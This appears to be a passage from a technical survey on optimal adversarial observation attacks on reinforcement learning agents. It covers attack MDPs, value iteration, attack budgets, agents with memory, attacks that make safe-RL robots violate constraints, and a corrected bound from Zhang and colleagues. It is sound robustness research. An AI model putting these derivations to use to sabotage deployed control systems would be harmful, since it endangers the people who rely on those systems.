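The worst-case value, which is the victim's value under an optimal adversary, is unique, but more than one adversary may achieve it. Grand-Clément warns against speaking of "the" optimal policy of a Markov decision process, since any rule for choosing among the best actions is optimal, including a random one. In the trap example, every observation is equally harmful once the victim has fallen in.

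### Continuous states

There may be no worst observation when there are infinitely many possible values, as there are for a robot's joint angles or for observations in an $\ell_\infty$ ball. Suppose that the observation $\hat{s}$ can be any number from 0 to 1, and that the victim takes a harmful action with probability $\hat{s}$ when $\hat{s} < 1$ but never takes it when $\hat{s} = 1$. The adversary can then bring the probability of the harmful action arbitrarily close to 1, but no observation makes it equal to 1.

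Within a single state, this cannot happen if the perturbation set is compact and the expected outcome varies continuously with the observation. For a set of sensor readings, compact means bounded and including its boundary, so the usual norm ball qualifies. A neural network that outputs action probabilities normally meets the continuity condition, since it is built from continuous functions. A victim that always takes its highest-scoring action does not, because a tiny change in the observation can switch its action. But if it has finitely many actions, the adversary can cause only finitely many outcomes in each state, so one of them must be the worst.

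The adversary also needs a single rule that covers all states and is regular enough for its expected reward to be well defined. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) handles this problem for uncertain transition probabilities with two theorems. Berge's maximum theorem gives conditions for the optimum to vary continuously with the state, and a measurable selection theorem combines the optimal choices in different states into one sufficiently regular rule. The paper then finds a unique solution among bounded continuous functions. The same steps work for the attack MDP if the rewards are bounded and continuous and the victim's policy, the transition probabilities and the perturbation sets all vary continuously.

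Zhang and colleagues call these requirements mild regularity assumptions in their 2021 paper. They matter little in practice, because if the minimum does not exist, the infimum, the lowest level the adversary can approach, replaces it. An attack that comes very close to the infimum does essentially the same damage as one that reaches it would.

### Computing the worst-case value

For a finite problem, Zhang and colleagues give an equation for the worst-case value directly, without the change of sign. They define an operator that takes a guess $V$ for the value of each state and returns a new one:

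$$(\mathcal{L}V)(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big].$$

The only minimum is over observations. There is no maximum over actions, because the victim's policy is fixed.

The operator is a contraction for the same reason as the one for $V^*$. For any one observation, two guesses that differ by at most $D$ give results that differ by at most $\gamma D$. Taking the minimum over observations, like taking a maximum, cannot increase this bound. Repeated application therefore converges to a unique solution $\tilde{V}$ from any initial guess.

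The solution of $\tilde{V} = \mathcal{L}\tilde{V}$ is the worst-case value. Multiplying the equation by −1 turns the minimum into a maximum and gives the attack MDP's Bellman optimality equation, whose solution is minus the worst-case value. An adversary is therefore optimal if, in each state, it shows an observation that attains the minimum in $\mathcal{L}\tilde{V}$.

The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues derive from this is short:

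1. Set $V(s) = 0$ for every state.
2. Go through the states in turn. For each $s$, compute the sum in the definition of $\mathcal{L}$ for every observation in $B(s)$, and replace $V(s)$ by the smallest result.
3. Repeat step 2 until no value changes by more than a chosen threshold.

In the trap example, the first sweep compares 1, 0 and 0.9 and picks $X$, as the greedy attack does, because the trap's estimated value is still 0. That sweep lowers the estimate to −1, and the second sweep lowers it to −1.9. In the second sweep, $X$ and $Y$ are tied at 0. In the third, $Y$ gives $0.9 + 0.9 \times (-1.9) = -0.81$ and becomes the better choice. The algorithm has found the optimal attack by then, but it needs 66 sweeps to bring the value within 0.01 of −8.1.

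The error can exceed the threshold in step 3. If no value changes by more than $\Delta$ in the last sweep, the error can still be as large as $\gamma\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 0.99 for $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.01. Grand-Clément's rule for ordinary value iteration is to continue until the changes are below $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable error, not the perturbation budget. For an error of 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1, this takes at most 922 sweeps at $\gamma = 0.99$. An attack read off from values with error $\varepsilon$ may fall short of the worst one by up to $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, so finding a nearly optimal attack can require more precision than finding the value.

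### The cost of a sweep

As Zhang and colleagues print the algorithm, it adds up over all actions and next states again for every observation. With $|S|$ states, $|A|$ actions and no limit on the perturbation, one sweep takes about $|S|^3|A|$ multiplications. Most of this work is repetition, because the sum over next states does not involve the observation. It is enough to compute

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

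once for each action, and then to average these numbers with the weights $\pi(a \mid \hat{s})$ for each observation. A sweep then takes about

$$|S|^2|A| + |A|\sum_s |B(s)|$$

multiplications, which is at most $2|S|^2|A|$. For 1,000 states and four actions, this reduces the work from four billion multiplications to eight million at most.

According to Grand-Clément, a sweep of ordinary value iteration, which looks for the best policy, also takes on the order of $|S|^2|A|$ operations. Finding the worst attack on a given policy is therefore about as hard as finding the best policy without an attack. McMahan and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result that also covers attacks on actions and on the environment's state. They show that planning in the attack MDP finds an optimal attack in polynomial time, and that an attacker who does not know the environment or the policy can learn an optimal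 attack from a polynomial number of samples.

The exact method's running time is polynomial in the number of states, but that can still be far too slow. Ten sensors with 100 possible readings each give $10^{20}$ states, and a game screen gives vastly more. The exact method is useful for small problems and for checking other attacks against a known answer. For larger problems, researchers use reinforcement learning to train an adversary that solves the attack MDP approximately. Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Optimal attacks on Reinforcement Learning policies*, listed a more efficient way to compute optimal attacks as future work.

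### How close one-step attacks come

Policy iteration, another standard way to solve a Markov decision process, helps explain why some simpler attacks work well. Applied to the attack MDP, it computes the value of the current attack, changes the observation in each state to the one that does the most harm according to those values, and repeats until nothing changes. If it starts from an adversary that always shows the true state, the first round uses the victim's natural action values $Q_\pi(s,a)$. If the victim is deterministic, this round selects, in each state, the observation that makes the victim take the action with the lowest natural value.

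Pattanaik and colleagues published an attack in 2017 that follows the same idea, using gradients to search for the observation. Venkatesh and colleagues use a rule of the same form to generate false observations during training, but they test their agents against learned adversaries. Unlike the greedy attack, this rule looks ahead. In the trap example, the action that follows $Y$ has a natural value of −8.1, compared with 9 for the action that follows $X$, so the rule correctly picks $Y$.

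The rule uses natural action values, which are calculated as if the attack will stop after the current step. It can therefore miss a route through a state that is safe if the victim then sees accurately but disastrous if the attack continues. Later rounds of policy iteration correct this by using the victim's values under attack.

Russo and Proutiere measured the difference in a 6 by 6 gridworld. The victim tries to reach either of two opposite corners and is penalised 1 for every step, and the adversary may report a neighbouring cell instead of the true one. Under the optimal attack, the victim never reaches a corner from 27 of the 34 possible starting cells. The number is 26 for an attack based on natural action values, and 10 for an adaptation of the attack by Huang and colleagues, which only tries to make the victim's preferred action less likely. In this small problem, most of the benefit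 came from taking action values into account, and full planning added one more cell.

A gridworld in the 2021 paper by Zhang and colleagues shows how much damage an exactly optimal attack can do. The victim earns 1 if it reaches a target and loses 1 whenever it hits a trap. Without an attack, its policy leads it to the target. The optimal adversary, which can also report only neighbouring cells, makes it hit a trap repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues give the resulting reward as minus infinity. This is the undiscounted total, because with their discount factor of 0.9 the discounted value cannot fall below −10. The victim uses a table instead of a neural network, so the attack does not depend on errors in how a network processes its input. The policy is fragile because the right action in one cell can be disastrous in a neighbouring cell.

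### What Russo and Proutiere proved and tested

Besides the relation $\hat{V}_\nu = -V_{\pi\circ\nu}$, Russo and Proutiere prove one for action values. For a deterministic victim that takes action $\pi(\hat{s})$ when it sees $\hat{s}$, the adversary's value for showing $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ is

$$\hat{Q}_\nu(s,\hat{s}) = -Q_{\pi\circ\nu}(s,\pi(\hat{s})).$$

An adversary that can see the victim's actions needs to learn only one value per action in each state, rather than one per possible observation. Russo and Proutiere prove that attacks can do only limited damage to a policy that varies smoothly with the observation.

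They then tested the approach on four simulated control tasks without giving the adversary the environment's equations. The adversary learned its attack with DDPG, an algorithm suited to continuous actions. They compared it with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues, using the same budget of 0.05 for both. In MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, the learned attack reduced the victim's reward by 49.9 percent on average, and the gradient attack by 14.5 percent. The reductions were 16.5 and 6.3 percent in Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, and 10.4 and 1.0 percent in a version of MountainCar with continuous actions. In LunarLander, a spacecraft landing task, the learned attack reduced the reward by 17.9 percent, while the gradient attack made almost no difference.

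DDPG only approximates a solution of the attack MDP, so the agent's true worst-case return may be lower than its return under the attacks that Russo and Proutiere call optimal. The gap between the two attacks does not measure the benefit of planning alone, because the gradient method can fail to find the most harmful observation within the ball, even by its own criterion.

The worst attack depends on the policy being attacked, and the MountainCar results offer some evidence of this. The reduction was 49.9 percent for the victim that the adversary trained against, but averaged 28.5 percent over three victims trained by the same method. That average is still about twice the damage done by the gradient attack, so much of what the adversary had learned also worked on the other victims.

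In Pong, Russo and Proutiere simplified the problem by describing each screen with four numbers for the positions of the ball and the two bats. At each step, the adversary could move one of these objects by one pixel in the image shown to the victim. A human observer would hardly notice, but in Pong a one-pixel shift can change whether the bat appears to be in line with the ball. The victim began with a perfect score, and after about 500 training games the adversary had pushed it close to the lowest score possible.

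### A three-state example in full

In their 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how much natural and worst-case values can differ. It has three states ($S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$), two actions ($A_1$ and $A_2$) and a discount factor of 0.99. The adversary may show the agent any state at any time.

The paper's printed transition table is inconsistent with the rest of the example. For instance, the table has $A_1$ lead from $S_2$ to $S_3$, but the reward list includes a reward for taking $A_1$ and remaining in $S_2$. The paper's quoted values fit a simple reading, in which $A_1$ always keeps the agent in its current state and $A_2$ moves it from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$, and from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. The victim receives a reward of 1 for moving on from $S_1$ or for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and 0 otherwise.

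Each state therefore has one right action, with reward 1, and one wrong action, with reward 0. A victim that always takes the right action has a value of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. The table gives the values of this policy and four others. An entry with one number applies to all three starting states, and an entry with three numbers lists the values for $S_1$, $S_2$ and $S_3$ in that order.

| Policy | Natural value | Worst-case value |
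|---|---|---|
| Right action every time | 100 | 0 |
| Right action with probability 0.8 | 80 | 20 |
| Each action with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Always $A_1$ (stay) | 0, 100, 100 | 0, 100, 100 |
| Always $A_2$ (move on) | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 | 33.67, 33.00, 33.33 |

The first policy moves on when it sees $S_1$ and stays when it sees $S_2$ or $S_3$. An adversary can make it stay in $S_1$ by showing it $S_2$, and make it move on from the other two states by showing it $S_1$. The victim then takes the wrong action every time and earns nothing. The same is true of any deterministic policy that stays in one state and moves on from another, as six of the eight do.

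The second policy is a softened version of the first that takes the right action with probability 0.8. The same false observations reduce this probability to 0.2, so the average reward is 0.2 per step and the worst-case value is $0.2/0.01 = 20$. More generally, if the victim takes the right action with probability $x \ge 0.5$ in each state, its natural value is $100x$ and its worst-case value is $100(1-x)$. Randomising more therefore lowers the natural value and raises the worst-case value by the same amount, until both equal 50 at $x = 0.5$.

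The greedy attack is optimal against all of these policies, unlike in the trap example. Against the first three, the adversary can force the same low expected reward in every state, so it gains nothing by steering the victim towards a particular state. The last two policies ignore the observation, so no attack affects them.

Always staying has the highest worst-case value from $S_2$ and $S_3$, but it earns nothing from $S_1$, where randomising evenly earns 50. Zhang and colleagues prove that no memoryless policy in this example is optimal from all three states.

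## How the attacker's problem changes with memory, budgets and other goals

The attack MDP needs only the true state because that state determines which observations the adversary may show, and the state and the observation together determine the probabilities of what happens next. If any of this also depends on the past, the adversary can usually add the relevant part of the past to its state. The resulting process has a larger state space but is still a Markov decision process, so if it is finite, it has a deterministic optimal attack that value iteration can find.

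### Victims with memory

In the example with the states $s_0$, $g$ and $b$, suppose the victim takes $a_2$ when its current and previous observations are both $b$, and $a_1$ otherwise. Without an attack, it always takes $a_1$ in $s_0$, and its value is 4.26. An adversary that shows $b$ only in $s_0$ succeeds only when the victim has just come from the real $b$, and this lowers the value to 3.39. Showing $b$ in every state lowers it further, to 1.19. The choice of action in $g$ makes no difference, so showing $b$ there has no immediate effect, but it leads the victim to take $a_2$ at the next step.

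An attack MDP with three states cannot represent this kind of preparation. The adversary's state has to be the true state together with the victim's memory $m$. If the victim updates its memory to $f(m,\hat{s})$ when it sees $\hat{s}$, the new transition probabilities are

$$\hat{p}\big((s',m') \mid (s,m),\hat{s}\big) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid m,\hat{s})\,p(s' \mid s,a) \quad \text{if } m' = f(m,\hat{s}),$$

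and zero for any other $m'$. A victim that also remembers its actions or rewards needs an update rule that includes them.

Many Atari agents read the last four screens at once. If the adversary can rewrite all four at every step, the four screens together are the observation, and the adversary's state needs no additions. If it can alter only the newest screen, its state must also include the previous three as the victim saw them. With 1,000 possible screens, there are up to $1{,}000^4$, or a trillion, combinations.

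A recurrent neural network summarises the past in a hidden vector, which it updates at every step. An adversary that knows the network can compute this vector from the observations it has shown the agent. The vector takes continuous values, so the adversary can no longer list all the states and has to solve the problem approximately.

McMahan and colleagues prove that for a victim with finite memory, the size of the adversary's problem is polynomial in the size of the environment and of the victim's policy. They measure the policy as a table with one row for each history the victim can remember. If the victim remembers everything, this table grows exponentially with the horizon, although the algorithm is still polynomial in the size of the table. After $t$ steps there are up to $|S|^t$ possible sequences of observations, and the adversary cannot treat any two as the same because an arbitrary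 victim may respond differently to each. With ten states and 20 steps, there can be $10^{20}$ full-length sequences alone.

A victim is much easier to attack when its memory can be summarized briefly. For the victim in the example, the summary needs only one bit, which records whether the last observation was $b$.

### Limits on the number or cost of attacks

Suppose the adversary has a perturbation budget for each step and can also alter at most $N$ observations in an episode. It then has to track the number of attacks it has left, $n$, so its state becomes $(s,n)$, where $n$ runs from 0 to $N$. This gives $|S|(N+1)$ states, or 21,000 for 1,000 true states and 20 attacks. Showing the true state leaves $n$ unchanged, showing a false one reduces it by one, and at $n=0$ the adversary can only show the true state.

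Planning matters more when the adversary has few attacks. In the trap example, the victim earns 1 per step until the adversary interferes. If the adversary has one attack and minimises the immediate reward, it shows $X$, and the victim loses one reward, leaving a value of 9. If it plans ahead, it shows $Y$, and the value drops to −8.1, as low as with unlimited attacks.

Attacks may also differ in cost. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Cost Constrained Adversarial Attacks For Multiple Agent Systems*, consider several adversaries, each with its own budget, attacking several victims. The state includes every adversary's unspent budget, and the adversaries can find the optimal attack by working backwards from the last step. In the paper's example, two adversaries attack two victims that move between three locations for five steps. Each adversary has 10 units to spend, and an attack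 costs between one and three units, depending on who attacks whom. There are nine combinations of true locations and 121 of unspent budgets, so there are at most 1,089 states per time step. The victims earned about 51 percent of their normal reward under the optimal attack, compared with about 84 percent under random attacks.

If the budgets refill at every step, past spending does not affect what the adversaries can do next, so no counter is needed. Lu and colleagues solve this case too, by finding the best way to divide each step's budget in every state. The victims kept 28 percent of their normal reward, but the costs and the chances of success were also different, so this figure does not show how much the refilling itself adds.

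### Perturbations that change slowly

Within the usual norm ball, a false reading can be far too high at one step and far too low at the next. Many real errors, such as the drift of a badly calibrated sensor, change gradually. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, therefore add a second limit. If $p_t = \hat{s}_t - s_t$ is the perturbation at step $t$, the adversary must satisfy both

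$$\|p_t\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad \|p_t - p_{t-1}\| \le \bar{\varepsilon}.$$

The observations the adversary can choose from at each step now depend on the previous perturbation, so the adversary's state is $(s_t, p_{t-1})$. For a robot with 11 sensor readings, the state grows from 11 numbers to 22. The second limit has no effect once $\bar{\varepsilon}$ reaches $2\varepsilon$, because two points in a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ are never more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. Liang and colleagues set $\bar{\varepsilon} = \varepsilon/5$ in most of their experiments, so the perturbation takes at least ten steps to move from one edge of the ball to the opposite edge.

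They argue that the second limit can make an adversary stronger, since a smaller search space makes good attacks easier to find. This can be true of a learned adversary, but an optimal one can't gain from the second limit, because every attack that satisfies both limits was already available under the first.

*TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lets the second limit change over time. The limit grows at each step by a fixed fraction of the size of the last perturbation, which allows an attack to build up. The adversary's state must then include the current limit as well as the previous perturbation. The paper's worst-case equation is simpler, since it lets the adversary choose any point in the ball of radius $\varepsilon$ at every step. It therefore errs on the safe side by overestimating the harm that a gradual attack can do within the ball.

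### One process for four kinds of attack

The same approach works for an adversary that can interfere with more than the observation. McMahan and colleagues construct a "meta-MDP" that covers attacks on any combination of the state, observation, action and reward. It splits each time step into four parts, and the adversary's state records what has happened so far within the step. A dagger marks a quantity after the adversary has had the chance to change it.

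| Adversary's state | Its choice | What the process draws next |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | A state $s^\dagger$ | An observation $o$, given $s^\dagger$ |
| $(s,o)$ | An observation $o^\dagger$ | The victim's action $a$, from $\pi(\cdot \mid o^\dagger)$ |
| $(s,o,a)$ | An action $a^\dagger$ | A reward $r$, given $s$ and $a^\dagger$ |
| $(s,o,a,r)$ | A reward $r^\dagger$ | The next state, given $s$ and $a^\dagger$ |

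Each row uses the values as altered in earlier rows, so the $s$ in the second row is the $s^\dagger$ from the first. The permitted changes may depend on anything in the adversary's current state. Allowing only the unaltered value in a row rules out that kind of attack. If observations reveal the state and the adversary can change only the observations, the meta-MDP is a more detailed form of the attack MDP.

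The adversary receives its own reward $g(s,a,r^\dagger)$ only at the end of each time step. Setting $g = -r^\dagger$ gives the usual aim of minimising the victim's reward. If the aim is to make the victim imitate a target policy, $g$ can instead be 1 whenever the action matches that policy. Since one time step now consists of four transitions, the discount factor per transition becomes $\gamma^{1/4}$. The first reward arrives after three transitions, which multiplies all values by $\gamma^{3/4}$ but does not change which attack is best.

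The meta-MDP has

$$|S| + |S||O| + |S||O||A| + |S||O||A||\mathcal{R}|$$

states, where $O$ is the set of observations and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of possible rewards. With 100 states, 100 observations, four actions and two possible rewards, this comes to 130,100. The polynomial-time result of McMahan and colleagues rests on this count, so it requires either finitely many possible rewards or an adversary that cannot change the reward. Without reward attacks, the adversary does not need to store the reward, and the last term disappears.

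The same condition applies when the adversary knows neither the environment nor the policy and has to learn its attack from samples. It then runs a standard reinforcement learning algorithm while it attacks, treating each episode as a new one against the same victim. It must see the states, observations, actions and rewards as they occur, but it doesn't need to store them after each time step.

Splitting the time step also helps in large environments with linear structure. In a linear Markov decision process, each transition probability is the inner product of a known feature vector for the state and action and a second vector for the next state. Efficient learning algorithms exist for such processes. The transition probabilities of the attack MDP multiply the victim's policy by the environment's probabilities, so they are quadratic even if both factors are linear. Each transition in the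 meta-MDP involves only one of these factors. McMahan and colleagues prove that if the environment and the victim's policy are both linear, the meta-MDP is too, and its dimension is at most one more than the larger of their dimensions.

They compare three kinds of attack in a 10 by 10 grid with lava in some cells. The victim earns 1 for every step it spends at the goal and loses 20 each time it enters lava, and an episode lasts 20 steps. The adversary can act only in two regions near opposite corners. Without an attack, the victim's value is 3. The optimal observation attack reduces it to −100, and the optimal action attack reduces it to −160. An adversary that can impose any action always does at least as much damage as one that can only provoke actions through false observations. The optimal attack on the true state keeps the victim away from the goal but reduces the value only to 0.

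### Making the victim unsafe

In safe reinforcement learning, each step has a cost $c(s,a,s')$ as well as a reward. The cost measures how badly the agent violates a safety rule, such as a speed limit. The agent tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected discounted cost below a threshold $\kappa$. An adversary may then care more about the cost than about the reward.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, define two attack MDPs for this setting. They have the same states, permitted observations and transition probabilities as the ordinary one, and differ only in what the adversary receives. The maximum-cost adversary receives the victim's expected cost,

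$$\hat{r}_c(s,\hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,c(s,a,s').$$

The maximum-reward adversary receives the same expression with $R$ in place of $c$, so it tries to increase the victim's reward. Suppose the victim's policy earns the most reward of all policies that respect the threshold. Any policy that earns more must break the threshold, so an adversary that succeeds in raising the reward also makes the victim unsafe. A victim that monitors only its reward will not notice anything wrong.

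Liu and colleagues tested both attacks on simulated robots. In the "run" tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but must obey a speed limit and stay between two boundaries. In the "circle" tasks, it follows a circle that extends beyond the safe area. Each entry in the table gives the average reward per episode, followed by the average cost.

| Task | No attack | Maximum cost | Maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
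| Car, run | 561, 0.2 | 625, 184 | 625, 184 |
| Drone, run | 346, 0 | 340, 79 | 359, 79 |
| Ant, run | 703, 1.3 | 693, 66 | 714, 121 |
| Car, circle | 447, 1.3 | 248, 39 | 296, 89 |
| Drone, circle | 707, 4.6 | 153, 24 | 122, 20 |
| Ant, circle | 187, 4.5 | 186, 67 | 232, 81 |

Attacks that maximised the robots' reward made them about as unsafe as attacks that maximised the cost, and clearly more unsafe in three of the tasks. An attack designed to change the robots' actions as much as possible reduced their reward but did not reliably raise the cost. Liu and colleagues suggest that a robot doing badly at its task may stay away from dangerous areas.

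The attacks in the table are approximations that use gradients to search for the observation that leads to the highest cost or reward if the attack stops after the current step. An exact maximum-cost attack would always cause at least as much expected cost as a maximum-reward attack. An exact maximum-reward attack would never lower the expected reward, because the adversary could show the agent the true observations. The approximate version did lower the reward in the car and drone circle tasks.

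### Reward-preserving attacks

Training against a very strong adversary can fail because the task becomes impossible. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a narrow bridge an agent must cross to reach its goal. If the adversary removes all useful information while the agent is on the bridge, training can't teach it to get across. Away from the bridge, an equally strong attack may do little harm.

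The paper keeps the adversary's goal of reducing reward but adds a constraint. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the best action value without an attack, and $Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)$ the best that an agent can achieve against the strongest adversary. An attack is $\alpha$-reward-preserving if, for every state and action, a policy adapted to the attack can still achieve at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[Q^*(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big].$$

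For example, if the two values are 10 and 2 and $\alpha = 0.6$, the attack must leave a value of at least 6.8 achievable. At $\alpha = 0$ the constraint has no effect.

This is hard to express as a perturbation set, because whether an observation is permitted in one state depends on what the adversary will do in later ones. Calculating the required value for each state and action does not solve the problem either, because in general those values do not satisfy the Bellman equations of any Markov decision process. The paper's method therefore trains a neural network to estimate the future return for perturbations of different sizes. At each step, it uses these estimates to find the largest perturbation that seems to preserve enough reward. The adversary then draws the actual size at random, usually below that level and occasionally above it.

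In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, training with $\alpha = 0.6$ gave the best results. Agents trained against perturbations of one fixed size did well only against attacks of about that size. The agent trained with $\alpha = 0.6$ earned more reward than those agents over a wide range of attack sizes, and more than agents trained against perturbations of random sizes. These results come from one task, with three training runs per setting.

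### The rate-distortion attack

Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, change the objective. Their adversary acts while the victim is still learning, and the victim knows the rule behind the attack. A deterministic attack may then achieve nothing. For example, if the adversary always swaps two states, the victim can swap them back.

The adversary therefore randomises. Let $X$ be the environment's true transition probabilities and $Y$ the ones the victim learns from its false observations. The adversary chooses the distribution of $Y$ given $X$ that minimises the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which measures how much $Y$ reveals about $X$, while keeping the expected cost of the attack within a budget. The name comes from rate-distortion theory, a branch of information theory that studies the same kind of trade-off in data compression.

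Suppose two environments are equally likely, and the adversary tosses a coin to decide which one the victim appears to be in. The mutual information is then zero, and the victim can do no better than guess. With $|S|$ states, the adversary can get a similar effect from observations alone by randomly choosing one of the $|S|!$ ways to relabel the states and applying it throughout training.

The guarantee is a lower bound on regret, the value the victim loses by not knowing the true environment. Suppose each environment has a different optimal policy, and any other policy loses more than $\delta$ there. If $P_e$ is the lowest possible probability of guessing the environment wrongly, the expected regret is at least $\delta P_e$, whatever the victim does. In the two-environment case, $P_e$ is 1/2. In one example with three states, the regret was 3.84, or 44.3 percent of the value without an attack.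 The bound is weak when one policy does nearly as well as the optimal policy in every environment, because $\delta$ is then close to zero.

### Where adding to the state is not enough

All the adversaries that solve an attack MDP know the true state. An adversary that receives only a noisy signal about the state faces a partially observable process. It can add its belief about the true state to its own state, but even with only two true states there are infinitely many possible beliefs. It could instead respond only to its latest signal, but McMahan and colleagues cite a proof that even approximating the best deterministic rule of this kind is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP.

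Other difficulties arise when a constraint applies to an average over episodes. In the trap example, suppose that the adversary may make at most half an attack per episode on average. A deterministic adversary attacks either in every episode or in none, because nothing in this example is random, so it has to leave the victim's value at 10. A randomising adversary can toss a coin at the start of each episode and show $Y$ only on heads. The average value is then

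$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times (-8.1) = 0.95.$$

The attacker must toss the coin only once per episode and remember the result. If it tossed again at every step, it would sooner or later attack in every episode.

A counter cannot enforce such a limit, because what is allowed in one episode depends on what would have happened in others. The adversary faces a constrained Markov decision process, the same kind of problem as an agent in safe reinforcement learning. In a proof about such agents, Liu and colleagues use the coin toss to mix a safe policy with an unsafe one, so that the expected cost exactly equals the threshold. Requiring the attack to be statistically undetectable raises a similar problem, because it restricts the probabilities of whole sequences of observations.

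Finally, the victim may adapt. If it changes its policy by a fixed rule that the adversary knows, the adversary can in principle add the current policy to its state, although a neural network policy could add millions of numbers. If the victim instead chooses its policy with the adversary's response in mind, the adversary no longer faces a fixed decision process. Liang and colleagues treat this as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They train each side in turn against a mixture of the other's earlier policies, and look for a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone.

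## Bounds on the value an attack can remove

Solving the attack MDP gives the exact worst-case value, but requires either the environment's transition probabilities or many samples. A looser bound requires little more than a limit on how far the adversary can shift the victim's action probabilities.

The action shift $d$ is the largest total variation distance the adversary can create in any state:

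$$d = \max_{s} \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big).$$

It depends on the policy and the perturbation sets, and not on the transitions or rewards. If $d = 0$, the victim behaves the same under every attack and loses nothing. Theorem 5 in the 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues covers the other cases. Let $M$ be the largest absolute reward, $\max|R|$. For every starting state, the theorem states that

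$$V_\pi(s) - V_{\pi\circ\nu^*}(s) \le \alpha\, d, \qquad \alpha = 2\Big[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big] M,$$

where $\nu^*$ is the optimal adversary. The loss is therefore at most proportional to the action shift. That conclusion is right, but the constant is slightly too small.

### The proof and its missing factor

Zhang and colleagues derive the theorem from a result that Achiam, Held and colleagues proved in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017). The result bounds how much an agent's return can change when a training step replaces one policy with another. It also applies to attacks, because an attack in effect replaces $\pi$ with the merged policy $\pi\circ\nu$, written $\pi'$.

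The proof uses the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state,

$$\rho_\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s).$$

These shares add up to 1. If $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward for one step from $s$, the value is

$$V_\pi = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\, r_\pi(s).$$

The sum is an average reward per step, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ turns it into a total.

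The difference between the two values then splits into two parts:

$$V_\pi - V_{\pi'} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\big(r_\pi(s) - r_{\pi'}(s)\big) + \sum_s \big(\rho_\pi(s) - \rho_{\pi'}(s)\big)\, r_{\pi'}(s)\Big].$$

The first sum compares the rewards of the two policies in the same states. The absolute differences between their action probabilities add up to at most $2d$, so this sum is at most $2Md$. The second sum arises because the attacked victim spends its time in different states. Achiam and colleagues prove that the absolute differences between $\rho_\pi$ and $\rho_{\pi'}$ add up to at most $2\gamma d/(1-\gamma)$, so the second sum is at most $2\gamma Md/(1-\gamma)$. Together,

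$$V_\pi - V_{\pi'} \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big[2Md + \frac{2\gamma Md}{1-\gamma}\Big] = \frac{2Md}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ multiplies both sums. Zhang and colleagues quote a version without this factor on the first sum, which gives the bound in Theorem 5, $2Md + 2\gamma Md/(1-\gamma)^2$.

### A two-state check

A small example shows that the factor matters. Let $\gamma = 0.5$, with a good state $G$ and a trap $T$. In $G$, the right action gives a reward of 1 and keeps the victim there, while the wrong action gives a reward of −1 and leads to $T$. In $T$, every action gives a reward of −1 and the victim never leaves. The victim always takes the right action when it sees $G$, but takes the wrong one with probability 0.01 when it sees $T$. The adversary may show $T$ when the true state is $G$, so $d = 0.01$.

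The natural value from $G$ is $1/(1-0.5) = 2$, and the value of being in the trap is −2. If the adversary always shows $T$, the value $V$ from $G$ satisfies

$$V = 0.99\,(1 + 0.5V) + 0.01 \times (-2),$$

which gives $V = 0.97/0.505 = 1.9208$. The victim loses 0.0792. With $M = 1$, the printed constant is $2(1 + 0.5/0.25) = 6$, so Theorem 5 allows a loss of at most 0.06. The corrected constant is $2/0.25 = 8$, which allows 0.08.

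The printed constant equals the corrected one multiplied by $1 - \gamma + \gamma^2$. At worst, when $\gamma = 0.5$, it is 25 percent too low. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a more typical value, it is only 1 percent too low, and the loss in this environment exceeds the printed bound only if $d$ is below about 0.0001. The error therefore makes the theorem false as printed but has little effect on its use.

Russo and Proutiere had already proved a correct bound in 2019. If $\|V_\pi\|$ is the largest absolute natural value in any state, the loss is at most

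$$\frac{2d}{1-\gamma}\,\big(M + \gamma \|V_\pi\|\big).$$

The proof compares the Bellman equations with and without the attack. In each step, the shift in the victim's actions changes the expected reward by at most $2dM$ and the discounted natural value of the next state by at most $2d\gamma\|V_\pi\|$. Summing these changes over the discounted future gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$. Since $\|V_\pi\|$ is at most $M/(1-\gamma)$, the bound is at most $2Md/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is the corrected form of Theorem 5.

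Russo and Proutiere's bound can be much smaller than the corrected theorem's if the victim's natural values are modest. In the earlier example with states $s_0$, $g$ and $b$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal policy's highest value is 4.84, although rewards of up to 1 allow values up to 10. Russo and Proutiere's bound is then about $107d$, compared with $200d$ for the corrected theorem.

### A sharper bound from the first different action

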